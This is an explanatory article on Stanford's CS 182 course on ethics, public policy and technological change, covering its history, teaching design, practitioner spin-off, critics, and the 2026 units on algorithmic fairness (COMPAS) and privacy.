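# Stanford's CS 182, the Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change course of Reich, Sahami and Weinstein

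## How the course began and what its first year looked like, 2018 to 2019

CS 182, Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change, is an undergraduate course at Stanford on the social effects of computing and who should be responsible for them. The philosopher and political theorist Rob Reich, the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein created the course and first taught it in its present form in the winter quarter of 2019. Students write code, a philosophy paper and a policy memo, which is a short paper advising a named decision-maker.

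When the course began, Reich directed Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Sahami had worked at Google in its early days and, according to the College Board, is one of the inventors of email spam filtering. Weinstein had held several posts in the Obama administration, among them deputy to the US ambassador to the United Nations. Hilary Cohen, a research fellow at Reich's center, helped the three professors work out the structure and then served as head teaching assistant. (The College Board dates the professors' joint class to 2016, but reporters found them still drafting it in the spring of 2018.)

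### Thirty years of CS 181

Stanford already had a computer ethics class, which Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, started in the 1980s as Computers, Ethics and Social Responsibility. John Mitchell, a later department chair, dates the class to 1986 in Stanford Engineering's *How the Computer Science Department is teaching ethics to its students*. Lesiv (2018), in *CS + Ethics*, a history of the class for the student newspaper, puts its start a few years later.

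Winograd worried mainly about war. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that would have relied on software nobody could test under real conditions. Winograd founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility the same year. In class, Nissenbaum lectured on Kant and utilitarianism while Winograd covered the duties of the profession. Stanford News' *How a new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science* lists a few of the students' questions, which were partly about weapons and partly about ordinary working life: whether to copy software freely, whether to care about military uses of one's work, and whether to hand in a project on time knowing that its bugs might ruin somebody else's.

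Nissenbaum then left for New York University, and Winograd, who told Lesiv "I'm not a philosopher", gave up the class. Eric Roberts, another computer scientist active in Winograd's organization, took it over in the 1990s and taught it into the 2000s. It became Computers, Ethics and Public Policy, or CS 181. Roberts kept the moral philosophers, added hacking, privacy, monopolies and intellectual property, and assigned essays comparing Kant with the utilitarians. Winograd and Nissenbaum's students had been volunteers, but by then the major had an ethics requirement, so a growing number of Roberts's students were there for the credit. Many of them seemed to regard the class as "time taken away from their start-up".

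Dev Bhargava, a student still finishing a master's degree, taught CS 181 in the spring of 2018. Lesiv reports that Stanford would not have offered the class without him. Nobody from the department watched a lecture in the first four weeks. Keith Winstein, an assistant professor, had taught the course to 150 students the quarter before. On the first day, he asked how many of them expected to write software that would affect people's safety, and two raised a hand.

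### Why the founders wanted a new course

The founders were by then well into planning. In February 2018, Singer (2018) quoted Weinstein in the New York Times article *Universities Rush to Roll Out Computer Science Ethics Courses* as saying that Stanford had a duty to lead, but that Carnegie Mellon, Caltech, Berkeley and MIT had one too. Public anger grew over the following months, as the Cambridge Analytica affair exposed how carelessly Facebook had handled its users' data and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to testify before Congress.

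In the week of that testimony, KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, sat in as the professors planned the privacy unit. Sahami, who was famous on campus for getting Zuckerberg to visit his class several years running, gave the example of a supermarket line. Other shoppers can see what is in his basket, and he probably doesn't mind, but he would reasonably expect a record of every basket over a lifetime to be private. Reich expected to have to remind students that privacy was worth caring about. "I'm tired of having engineers figure stuff out on our behalf," he told the reporter.

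The scandals were only part of the reason for the course. The three had talked about the idea for years, and they were also thinking about the slower rise of computer science at Stanford. In 2007 the university awarded more bachelor's degrees in English (92) than in computer science (70), according to The Ringer's *The Ethical Dilemma Facing Silicon Valley's Next Generation* (2019); by 2014 computer science was the most popular major on campus. In a 2021 interview with Jordan, *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology's Future*, Sahami said students would tell people they wanted to do a startup but have no problem in mind when asked what they wanted to solve.

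Ethics teaching had grown too, from a much lower base. In The Stanford Daily's *Tracking the ethics and technology curriculum at Stanford* (2021), student journalists sorted ten years of courses by keywords in their descriptions. Enrolment in technology courses rose from 23,550 in 2010–11 to 36,614 in 2019–20, while enrolment in courses combining technology with ethics rose from 1,775 to 2,465. Keyword sorting is crude, but correcting its errors could not plausibly close such a large gap between the two.

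### The claim that technology's effects depend on choices

The course rests on the claim that the effects of a technology are not fixed, which the founders present to students in the first lecture. The current slides for that lecture (Reich and Sahami, *CS 182*) begin the argument with Sahami's years in industry. Engineers make socially important decisions in code when they choose how to rank search results, what a social network should recommend, or which quantity a machine-learning system should maximize. Often they do not notice that they are doing so, and they deal with the consequences only after a scandal. Sahami compares them with the physicists who came to understand the wider meaning of their work after the Manhattan Project.

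The founders argue that a design reflects choices, which build some values into the product at the expense of others. The product's effect on people also depends on the laws and policies a society adopts. Because the values compete, somebody has to weigh them, and who gets to do so is a question of politics and power. Students will have a say as engineers, officials, voters or users, so the founders call learning to argue about these values a modern civic duty.

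Two examples in the slides show designers making very different decisions about privacy in systems that rely on phones. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple built a contact-tracing system in which nearby phones exchanged random identifiers over Bluetooth, without collecting anyone's location. A few months earlier, the Washington Post had reported that colleges were using students' phones to track where they went, in some cases computing a "risk score" from behavior such as visiting the library too rarely. Reich gave another example in Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021). Neither the company nor the police can read messages on WhatsApp or Signal, because the designers put privacy ahead of competing values such as national security. Reich objects that people inside companies now make nearly all such decisions for everyone else.

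These cases show that designers had alternatives, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the results. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had moved to Stanford, made roughly this point in an interview with The Ringer. He thought ethics was the wrong frame because hardly anyone in the industry makes "straight-up evil" decisions. In his view, people fail to foresee misuse because they have not studied earlier misuse. Sahami similarly complained that consequences go unnoticed, so the two seem to disagree mostly about the remedy. Foresight would have helped with many scandals, but it does not resolve the disagreement about what to build in the case of encryption, where everyone can see in advance that the same feature protects both dissidents and criminals.

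### Three lenses and two ethical frameworks

The founders had students approach each topic as a technologist, a philosopher and a policymaker would. Weinstein explained the approach to Jordan by saying that students first need to understand the technology well enough to see which values its designers favored, and then ask what they themselves value. When they find that other people value different things, they need some account of how a democracy resolves disagreements. The criminal justice unit, for example, covers fairness as a philosophical topic, technical methods for making algorithms fairer, and due process as a legal topic.

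The course brings students from different fields together instead of sending computer science majors to a moral philosophy class. Reich told The Stanford Daily that he wanted the students "in dialogue with one another in the same class". Each professor lectures on his own subject, and teaching assistants from several departments lead small weekly sections. The founders hired journalists to conduct interviews and write case studies, which students discuss along with primary documents. All students must first take Stanford's introductory programming class.

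The sections were partly a response to concerns about class size. Roberts had told Lesiv that an ethics class "really should be discussion based", and the founders were planning for hundreds of students. Reich replied that the layout of the room could matter more than the number of students, and he wanted a space where they could break into groups.

*CS182* (Reich and Sahami, 2026), the syllabus for the winter 2026 offering, sets out two philosophical frameworks. A consequentialist approach judges an action by its consequences; utilitarianism, the best-known version, favors whatever brings the greatest good to the greatest number. A deontological approach judges an action by moral rules, rights and duties. The syllabus applies both to a risk assessment algorithm, a program that estimates how likely a person charged with a crime is to offend again. A utilitarian might defend the program because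 it makes the community safer, while a deontologist might object that it treats some individuals unfairly, however much safer it makes everyone else.

Neither framework determines whether someone should support the program. A utilitarian who counts the harm of jailing people by mistake could oppose it, and a deontologist could prefer it to a prejudiced judge. This may be why the founders tie the theory to cases. Reich told Lesiv that setting Kant against Mill on paper would not interest students. Roberts had assigned more or less that essay. In The Nation's *Fixing Tech's Ethics Problem Starts in the Classroom*, Reich also warned against treating ethics as a checklist that an engineer can complete and put away.

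### The winter of 2019

About 300 students enrolled, including majors in history, philosophy and biology. The same team taught an evening version for the public that quarter. The four units covered algorithms that make decisions, privacy, autonomous systems, and the power of private platforms over speech. The founders announced through Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society, that they aimed for a "fundamental shift" in how students see their part in technological change, whatever their major or later career.

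Weinstein said of the lectures, "We run it like a talk show." The Ringer describes one in a standing-room-only auditorium, where he explained a California measure to replace cash bail with an algorithm that estimated whether an arrested person would return for a court date. Supporters saw the measure as a way to free people too poor to post bail, while critics feared that the software would reproduce racial bias. Weinstein had the students vote, and they split evenly.

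The same unit covered the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose prison sentence depended in part on a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment algorithm. The company behind COMPAS kept its code secret, so it was not entirely clear how the program produced the score or whether it was biased. Reich said in Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly* that publishing the code might not have helped much, since even the engineers who write such programs often cannot explain a particular result.

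The journalism nonprofit ProPublica had analysed COMPAS in 2016 and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants, who disproportionately received higher risk scores than white ones. Students worked with ProPublica's data, built their own risk assessment algorithm and checked it for fairness. One lesson was that bias can start before anyone writes code. If the police stop and arrest some groups more often, those groups have longer records, and a program trained on those records will reproduce the difference. Removing race from the data does not fix this. Jonathan Lipman, a sophomore in the class, gave the example of a segregated city, where a ZIP code gives the program nearly as much information as race would.

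For the unit on autonomous systems, students wrote a policy memo to Stanford's leadership about a future campus full of self-driving vehicles. They had to recommend how fast the vehicles should go, how to handle jaywalkers and what to do after a crash. Stanford Engineering describes a somewhat different question, whether the university should switch to a fully autonomous fleet, so the wording may have changed from year to year. In another exercise, students simulated how political polarization arises on a social network.

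The course became CS 182 in winter 2020, under its present title. Lesiv had expected it to replace CS 181, but CS 181 continued as a separate course. Winstein was among the faculty who taught CS 181, and his students finished with projects such as teaching ethics in local high schools, according to Béchard's *Time Out for Ethics* (2019). CS 181 was still running in spring 2024.

The founders described their design in a 2020 conference paper, *Teaching Computer Ethics*. Outside that paper, hard figures for the first year are scarce. The figure of 300 is a reporter's round number, and the press accounts include no count of teaching assistants and no evaluation scores. The founders described the early years to Jordan in 2021 without separating out the first. They said well over half the students came from computer science. These students tended to find the coding assignments "a total breeze"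 and were, in Reich's word, scared of the philosophy paper, while students from philosophy and political science complained that the coding was very hard. Sahami said that a majority named the philosophy paper as the assignment that taught them most. That is encouraging for a course built on mixing disciplines, but it is a teacher's summary of students' self-reported learning, and at least one student from the 2019 class later attacked the whole approach in print.

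## The evening class for professionals, the book and the reception of the course

In 2019, the founders taught an evening class for the general public alongside the undergraduate course. It later became the practitioner course, for technologists, policymakers and people in civil society organizations.

### From continuing education to a class for tech workers

Stanford Continuing Studies, the university's program for adult students, offered the first version of the evening class in winter 2019. The class website, Stanford University's *Ethics of Technological Disruption*, describes it as an adaptation of the new undergraduate class with the same teaching staff. It covered similar topics and added the attention economy, the competition among apps for people's time. The website starts with Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", and the question of whether it sets a high bar or a low one. Reid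 Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, were guests at the opening session, which Stanford PACS put online.

A year later the professors wanted to have a more immediate effect than they could by teaching undergraduates. They joined with Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital firm, to offer a version for tech professionals in Silicon Valley, according to Stanford Digital Education's *An invitation back to the classroom*. The class moved online during the pandemic and opened to applicants from the rest of the country and abroad.

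The 2021 class met on seven Wednesdays from February 3 to March 17, according to a participant's public *"Ethics, Public Policy and Technology Change" course notes*. Between the opening and concluding sessions, the class spent one evening each on privacy, platforms, AI and autonomous systems, algorithmic decisions, and inclusion and inequality. It also covered issues closer to the participants' working lives, such as how companies treat contractors compared with employees.

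Weinstein told Jordan that the response had overwhelmed the professors. People who designed products or dealt with regulators worried that raising doubts at work would keep them from being promoted. They could question their leaders' choices with peers from other companies without fear of retribution. Undergraduates seldom have that worry, so the small-group discussions served a purpose in the evening class that they did not serve in CS 182.

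For 2022 the professors advertised a class from January 19 to March 2, again online and on seven Wednesday evenings. Admitted applicants paid $300, with help for those who could not afford it. The announcement, on the website of the professors' book System Error, lists earlier guests including Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, and Safiya Noble, a scholar of bias in search engines. The professors also announced a second session for later in 2022, but it probably never took place, because Stanford Digital Education counts three runs before they decided to stop, and the classes of 2020, 2021 and early 2022 were those three.

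### The book and the "optimization mindset"

*System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* grew out of the undergraduate class and appeared in September 2021. Reich told Stanford HAI that Weinstein wanted the book to help policymakers understand the technology, Sahami had students, tech workers and investors in mind, and Reich himself wanted to show citizens that they could make a difference.

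The book mainly criticizes what the authors call the optimization mindset. Algorithms courses usually teach students to find the best solution to a problem that somebody has already specified. In an excerpt in Time, the authors argue that this habit grows into an outlook on life in which anything inefficient looks like a defect. People with this outlook tend not to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing or whether the number they are maximizing measures it.

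Facebook is their clearest example. The company said its mission was to bring people closer together, which is hard to measure, so it pursued user growth instead. In a 2016 internal memo, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president, wrote that anything connecting more people more often was "*de facto* good". By that standard, a feature that attracts users counts as progress even if it also spreads hate speech or exposes private data.

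Reich told Stanford HAI that the worst effect of the mindset is cynicism about democracy, which looks slow and wasteful to an optimizer. He thinks democratic institutions exist to fairly settle disagreements among citizens who want different things, not to maximize an outcome. The excerpt ends with a private dinner in Silicon Valley where the guests imagined a new state devoted to scientific progress. Reich asked whether it would be a democracy, and the answer was no, because democracy is too slow.

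The dinner is a single anecdote, and the excerpt includes no survey of what programmers in general believe. The argument about measurement is stronger, since a company run by lawyers could also mistake user growth for human connection. Adding privacy and civility to the measure, as an engineer might suggest, would probably help, but someone would still have to decide how much growth to give up for how much privacy. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein want democratic institutions to have a say in that decision. Their proposals include antitrust action, independent audits of algorithms and a federal privacy law.

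### How the class came back

In November 2022 the three professors gave a talk about the book at a ginger beer bar in Seattle. Megan Goering Mellin, a Stanford business school graduate who had taken the evening class that winter, attended. She had heard they were giving up the class, and after the talk she confronted them and told them what it had done for her cohort. They soon began preparing a new version with Mellin as managing director.

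The evening class for professionals opened on Stanford's own online platform in fall 2023, with more than 200 participants from employers including Meta, the State Department and PBS Kids. The fee was still $300. Participants split into groups of about ten after each lecture and kept talking on Slack during the week. About 250 more people followed the readings at their own pace. Guests included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alastair Mactaggart, who founded a privacy advocacy group in California.

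Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, spoke about online extremism. After a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two Christchurch mosques in 2019, she had helped found the Christchurch Call, an international effort against such material. She told the class that regulators might not need to define hate speech themselves, because the platforms' terms of service already contain reasonable standards. She thought the companies lacked the will and the staff to enforce them.

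The new version put more weight on what participants did afterwards. Stanford Digital Education reports that more than 90 alumni were still meeting the following spring on projects ranging from policy memos to discussions of AI's effects on the Global South.

Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which Reich used to direct, now offers the course as *Ethics, Technology, and Public Policy for Practitioners*. The center announced a spring 2026 class of seven Zoom sessions between May 4 and June 15, with applications closing on March 17. According to the announcement, the course now runs twice a year, at midday Pacific time in spring and in the evening in fall, to suit different time zones. It therefore probably ran in 2025 and will run again in fall 2026, though neither has been publicly confirmed.

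Applicants need no tie to Stanford. They choose their fee on a sliding scale and don't have to provide proof of income. A self-paced version includes the readings and the faculty's recorded lectures but not the guests, who speak under the Chatham House Rule (listeners may not reveal who said what). Past guests include Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and Signal president Meredith Whittaker. Frank McCourt, a businessman who campaigns for a less centralized internet, has helped fund the course since 2024.

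The practitioner course requires much less of its students than CS 182 does. It meets for seven two-hour sessions, a total of fourteen hours, while undergraduates spend that long in lectures and sections in three and a half weeks. Undergraduates are graded on attendance and participation as well as their papers and code, according to Stanford Law School's course listing, *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*. Practitioners read for a few hours before each session, discuss, and receive a record of completion that carries no credit. They don't get to find a value judgment in code they have run themselves, although many make such judgments at work.

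### What students and the press said

Stanford HAI called CS 182 one of the university's most popular undergraduate courses. About 300 students enrolled in 2019, and Times Higher Education's *Stanford students sour on big-tech careers amid ethics concerns* (2021) reports 250 two years later. But the course also counts toward requirements in the computer science major, so some students may have enrolled for the credit, as they did in Roberts's day.

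Much of the published praise comes from Stanford's own offices, and outside reporters focused more on the mood on campus than on what students learned. The Ringer treated the enrolment as a sign that students felt how serious the moment was. Most of the students journalists quoted spoke well of the course. Jonathan Lipman told Stanford News that he enjoyed how technical problems led into questions people had debated for centuries. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford students, professors emphasize ethics and social responsibility in tech* (2021), Afnaan Hashmi, a computer science student, called the class a step in the right direction and wanted schools to teach something similar.

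A member of the 2019 class wrote the harshest review, *CS182: The Bug in Stanford's CS Department*, for The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. The student accuses the professors of caricaturing engineers as people who cannot think ethically without instruction, and describes the philosophy as trivia, citing five minutes on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a few pages on the Panopticon and a chapter of Mill. The student also finds the course politically one-sided. One of the first readings called for workers to take over the technology sector, and the privacy lectures dwelt on American racism but, as far as the student could find, ignored state surveillance in China.

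The writer's best example is a student who satisfied the "fairness" requirement of the risk assessment assignment by telling the program to ignore previous offenses, which may be the best predictor of new ones. The writer takes this as proof that the assignment rewarded sloppy work. It could equally be a good demonstration of how fairness can reduce accuracy, if the student had to defend the choice. Grinnell College later used a version of the assignment that does require a memo justifying the model and admitting its limits. The complaint about thin philosophy is harder to answer. Sahami's report that most students learned most from the philosophy paper does not refute it, because students who had never written one would learn a lot even from a modest introduction.

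None of these accounts measures a change in the students, which is a weakness of the whole field. *Psychological Measurement Of Technology Ethics Education Using The REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025) finds that most existing measures of technology ethics teaching test only how well students reason in the abstract. A student could do well on such a test and still not raise an ethical concern in a product meeting.

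### Reuse at Grinnell College

The founders released their case studies under a Creative Commons license and put videos of expert panels online. Grinnell, a small liberal arts college in Iowa, adopted whole assignments. In fall 2023 Nicole Eikmeier, who teaches computer science there, assigned two projects that closely match CS 182's, one on predicting reoffending and one on polarization in a social network.

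Eikmeier's handout *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) states that Reich, Weinstein and Sahami wrote and designed the assignment for CS 182 and gave permission to use it, and that the changes were minor. The same acknowledgment appears in Eikmeier's handout *Social Network Simulation* (2023). It also thanks Michael Dworsky, a Stanford student who categorized the data on reoffending and built an early prototype.

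Eikmeier adapted the setting and, for at least the second project, the grading. Students received either "Satisfactory" or a request to revise, so that they would worry less about marks. One learning goal was to understand advanced algorithms in the context of their applications. Eikmeier could use the assignments without a teaching team of professors from three disciplines, which matters for colleges that could never assemble one.

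### Side by side or integrated

In 2020, Reich, Sahami and colleagues published *Teaching Computer Ethics: A Deeply Multidisciplinary Approach*. Trystan Goetze, a philosopher then working in Harvard's computer ethics program, argued in *Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education* (2023) that multidisciplinary teaching is the weakest of three kinds, using a scale from research on health science projects. In multidisciplinary work, each discipline studies a common problem separately and then shares its results. In interdisciplinary work, the disciplines work on the same project together but keep their own methods. Transdisciplinary work merges the methods into a new framework, in which a program that harms people would count as technically unsound.

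Suppose philosophers and data scientists are both interested in biased data. In the multidisciplinary model, they write separate studies and read each other's. In the interdisciplinary model, they examine one dataset together. In the transdisciplinary model, they might develop a kind of data science in which justice matters as much as statistical significance.

Goetze, who taught a dedicated ethics course at Dalhousie University in Canada, gives such courses as an example of multidisciplinary teaching. Students learn programming and ethics in separate courses and have to connect the two on their own after graduation. This makes it harder for them to see which values a technology contains. They may also come to see ethics as an afterthought or a formality. Goetze concludes that a program should be at least interdisciplinary, and that a separate course is a reasonable fallback where money or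 staff are short.

Goetze does not discuss CS 182, and different parts of the course fall at different points on the scale. The lectures are fairly multidisciplinary, since each professor speaks from his own field. The assignment on reoffending is interdisciplinary by Goetze's definition, because students read the code and compute error rates for different groups, and they need both to argue well about whether the model is fair. The course is not transdisciplinary, since the separate philosophy paper and policy memo keep the disciplines distinct. The founders' word "multidisciplinary" therefore understates how closely at least some of the students' work combines the disciplines.

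Goetze's objection is stronger when applied to the whole degree. Because CS 182 requires only introductory programming, its examples cannot draw on what students later learn about subjects like operating systems or compilers. Even if its assignments were better, a student could take the course one winter and never encounter an ethical question in another computer science class.

### The comparison with Harvard's Embedded EthiCS

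Harvard's program, Embedded EthiCS, tries to solve this problem by putting ethics inside the technical courses. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, founded it in 2017. Harvard already had two popular electives on technology and ethics, but Grosz, Grant and colleagues report in *Embedded EthiCS* (2019) that even committed students forgot about ethics once they were absorbed in a design task. The program repeats ethical reasoning in many courses to make it a habit.

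A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with the professor of a technical course to find an ethical problem in its material. The philosopher then leads one or two class meetings and sets an assignment. In a machine learning course, for example, students discussed theories of discrimination and then designed a fair hiring algorithm. The professor spends about three hours on the module, and one philosopher can serve three or four courses a term.

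The pilot covered 14 courses over three semesters. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed agreed that the sessions were interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. These surveys are more systematic than anything the founders have reported about CS 182 in interviews, but they measure students' interest, not whether the habit formed.

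*What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (Lattman, 2023), an article for Harvard's student magazine, describes a less enthusiastic audience. About 50 of the nearly 200 students in one course came to a session held two days after a midterm. The speaker spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible", and Lattman left without knowing what to do if a manager asked for harmful code. One student said the answers were obvious beforehand and another called most of the sessions "funny-bad", though others found them interesting and a welcome change from technical material.

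Simmons had told the Harvard Gazette that stand-alone courses can give the impression that ethics comes after the "real" work. The empty seats suggest that an embedded session can do the same, at least when attendance is optional and the exam is over. CS 182 has a whole quarter to build an argument and make students defend it in writing, while Embedded EthiCS has only an hour or two at a time but reaches people who would never choose an ethics course. Simmons told Lattman that Harvard could not put on a full set of team-taught seminars and needed something that would scale.

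Stanford now has both CS 182 and its own embedded ethics program, which it started with Harvard's help, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Reich told Jordan that the two approaches were complementary. The embedded modules are meant to ensure that students encounter some ethics, which CS 182 cannot do as long as students can meet their requirements with other classes.

### Whether concern survives a job offer

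Some students doubted that any course could compete with the salaries. Stanford's computer science and electrical engineering graduates started at an average of $114,000 in 2018. Jason He, a master's student in electrical engineering, told The Ringer that a six-figure offer was "pretty hard for students to turn down" after paying so much for their education. Nichelle Hall, a senior, had declined an interview at Google because of its plan for a censored Chinese search engine, but The Ringer reports that she might have set her qualms aside if Google had been her only option. Dworsky, who helped build the assignment on reoffending, was planning to join Facebook when KQED watched him present a case study on the company's facial recognition.

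Some students turned down opportunities at big technology companies. Hannah Mieczkowski, a doctoral student who helped teach the course, declined an interview at Google after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, a researcher on bias in AI. Still, The Stanford Daily's *Concerns over ethics, diversity lead some Stanford students to say no* (2021) reports that jobs at the big companies remained popular. Google told The Ringer in 2019 that it had seen no yearly decline in Stanford recruits.

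Job choices are an ambiguous test. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, advised worried students to join the big companies because they could fix the problems there. A graduate who took his advice would look the same in the hiring figures as one who had stopped caring.

Reich told Times Higher Education that students' concern seemed broad and genuine, though hard to quantify, but he did not claim that it would make them refuse jobs. He said one aim of the course was to challenge the belief that only insiders can restrain the industry, and he expected a decade or two of "pushing some of these decisions outside of companies". A student who takes a job at Google and later supports a strict privacy law would be consistent with that aim.

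## Algorithms, privacy and platforms in the 2026 course

Reich and Sahami taught CS 182 without Weinstein in winter 2026 and listed no third professor in the syllabus. Weinstein had left Stanford in 2024 to become dean of the Harvard Kennedy School, so he probably could not have taught the course after winter 2024. Seven course assistants, with backgrounds in computer science, philosophy, communication and political science, led the weekly sections.

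During the privacy unit, Reich made the front row of the lecture hall a "tech-free zone". His slides cite research suggesting that laptops distract their owners and the people sitting nearby.

Students completed five assignments, the last of which Stanford's *Assignments* page describes as a take-home final exam.

| Graded work | Due in 2026 | Standard version | Writing-intensive version |
|---|---|---|---|
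| Participation | All quarter | 20% | 15% |
| Fairness assignment | January 27 | 14% | 14% |
| Philosophy paper on privacy | February 12 | 20% | 30% (9% first version, 21% revision) |
| Social network simulation | February 26 | 6% | 6% |
| Group policy memo on AI | March 12 | 20% | 20% |
| Final reflection | March 17 | 20% | 15% |

The writing-intensive version, CS 182W, satisfies Stanford's requirement for a writing course in the major. Reich and Sahami said in the first lecture that it was limited to 100 students because the engineering school's writing tutors could not support more. This limit does not apply to the standard version.

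The two technical assignments make up only a fifth of the grade, and students earn much of that by writing about their results. A philosophy student who struggles with the code therefore puts less of their grade at risk than the complaints from the early years might suggest.

### The fairness assignment

The unit on algorithms includes an exercise on the course's own grading. Stanford's slides list alternatives, such as giving the highest grade to whoever works the most or assigning grades at random, and students discuss whether each would be fair, transparent and open to appeal. They then ask similar questions about criminal justice.

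In *Assignment #1*, Sahami (2026) asks students to imagine they have just joined JudgeSoft, a fictional company with a new risk assessment algorithm. Judges in Broward County, Florida, will use the algorithm's predictions as one of many factors in deciding whether to release people before trial. The chief technology officer has noticed CS 182 on the new employee's transcript and wants an investigation before the product ships.

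The data come from the county that ProPublica studied. Each row describes one person charged with a crime, including their juvenile and adult record, current charge, age, gender and race, and whether they later committed another crime. Sahami converts this into 41 yes-or-no inputs. Age, for example, becomes three inputs, so a 21-year-old has a 1 for "less than 25" and a 0 for each of the two older age bands. He groups more than 400 charge descriptions into 12 categories.

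The program is a perceptron, one of the simplest forms of machine learning. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the person will reoffend if the sum is above zero. The training procedure lowers the weights on a person's inputs when the program wrongly predicts that they will reoffend, and raises those weights when it misses someone who does. The version in the assignment averages these corrections over all the training data before changing the weights, and keeps the weights that have produced the most correct predictions so far. Students can read every line of code and every weight, which Eric Loomis could not do with COMPAS.

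Students begin by reading the code without running it. The original model leaves out age, gender and race, and they have to say whether it might be biased anyway. Next they train the model, test it on people who were not in the training data and compare the results for Black and white defendants with ProPublica's findings. Then they add age, gender and race, retrain the model and decide whether it is more or less fair.

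In the last step, students can change almost anything about the model. They might drop inputs, adjust weights by hand or train separate models for different groups. They must then defend the result in a memo of about 500 words to the chief technology officer, defining "fair" and admitting the model's limits. The memo is worth 18 of the 40 points, and Sahami warns that a complicated model will not impress the officer if the student struggles to justify it. A student could still tell the program to ignore earlier offenses, as The Stanford Review's critic complained, but would have to argue for that choice with numbers.

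### Why the fairness tests conflict

Students must judge their models by at least three of four concepts, which Reich and Sahami's slides on fairness define as follows:

- Anti-classification means that decisions ignore protected characteristics such as race, gender and age. Two people who are otherwise the same get the same decision.
- Classification parity means that an error rate is equal across groups. For false positives, Pr(flagged | does not reoffend, group) = Pr(flagged | does not reoffend).
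- Calibration means that a score predicts the same risk in every group, or Pr(reoffends | score, group) = Pr(reoffends | score).
- Disparate impact is a legal concept. A policy has a disparate impact if it affects groups differently, whether or not anyone intended it to, so here fairness means avoiding it.

COMPAS did not use race as an input, but ProPublica found that its error rates were very different for Black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had labeled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own numbers roughly support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a high-risk label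 reoffended.

Both sides could be right because they were using different tests. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 60% of the people the program flags go on to reoffend, and the program flags 60% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, which is 50 in the first and 30 in the second.

In the first group, the program flags 30 of the 50 reoffenders. Since they must make up 60% of everyone it flags, it also flags 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 18 of the 30 reoffenders and 12 of the 70 others, a false positive rate of about 17%. People in the first group who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second, even though flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend.

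The general relationship is:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here b is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend and t is the share of reoffenders the program flags. If v and t are the same for two groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone by mistake or never flags a reoffender. Calibration is a stricter condition than equal v because it applies at every score. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2017 that a program generally cannot satisfy both calibration and classification parity.

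A student can make the false positive rates equal by using a different cut-off for each race, but this violates anti-classification. Ignoring a protected characteristic can also cause problems. Women reoffend less than men with the same COMPAS score, according to notes for a University of Toronto course, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk.

The arithmetic also treats recorded rates of reoffending as the true rates. If uneven policing has inflated one group's recorded rate, a program can be perfectly calibrated to the records and still overstate that group's real risk. None of the tests can detect this from the records alone.

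### Whether the algorithm helps at all

A fair program might still be useless, so a later lecture covers evidence on results. Researchers can observe outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If judges jail young people with gang tattoos and release those without them, a program without data on tattoos will look more accurate on the released group than it would be on everyone.

Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this by comparing strict and lenient judges. According to the lecture slides' summary of the results, judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 62% of those released were arrested again. Strict judges also jailed many people with low predicted risk. If they had chosen by risk score, they could have jailed half as many people for the same predicted level of crime.

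That is a strong case for the algorithm in theory, but in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found that showing judges a risk assessment made little overall difference to their decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The two results are compatible, because a prediction can be better than a judge's and still have no effect if the judge does not act on it.

The lecture also covers John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people would choose fair principles if they did not know their own place in society. Students read several sections of an encyclopedia entry on Rawls beforehand, so the 2026 version seems to spend more time on him than the five minutes the critic remembered from 2019. They then consider the California bail measure on which the 2019 class split evenly. The state's voters rejected it in 2020.

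### Re-identification and differential privacy

The privacy unit also starts with an example from Stanford. Reich shows students 40 university systems that collect data about them, including door logs, email and meal purchases. He asks whether Stanford should combine the data to predict which students may be having a mental health crisis. Stanford already has the data, but in his slides Reich treats combining it as a possible harm separate from collecting or disclosing it.

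Sahami then explains why removing names does not make data anonymous. Massachusetts once released 135,000 records of state employees' hospital visits without names, and Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter list for $20. Six people in Cambridge shared his birth date, three of them men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney was therefore able to identify his health records, which she sent to his office.

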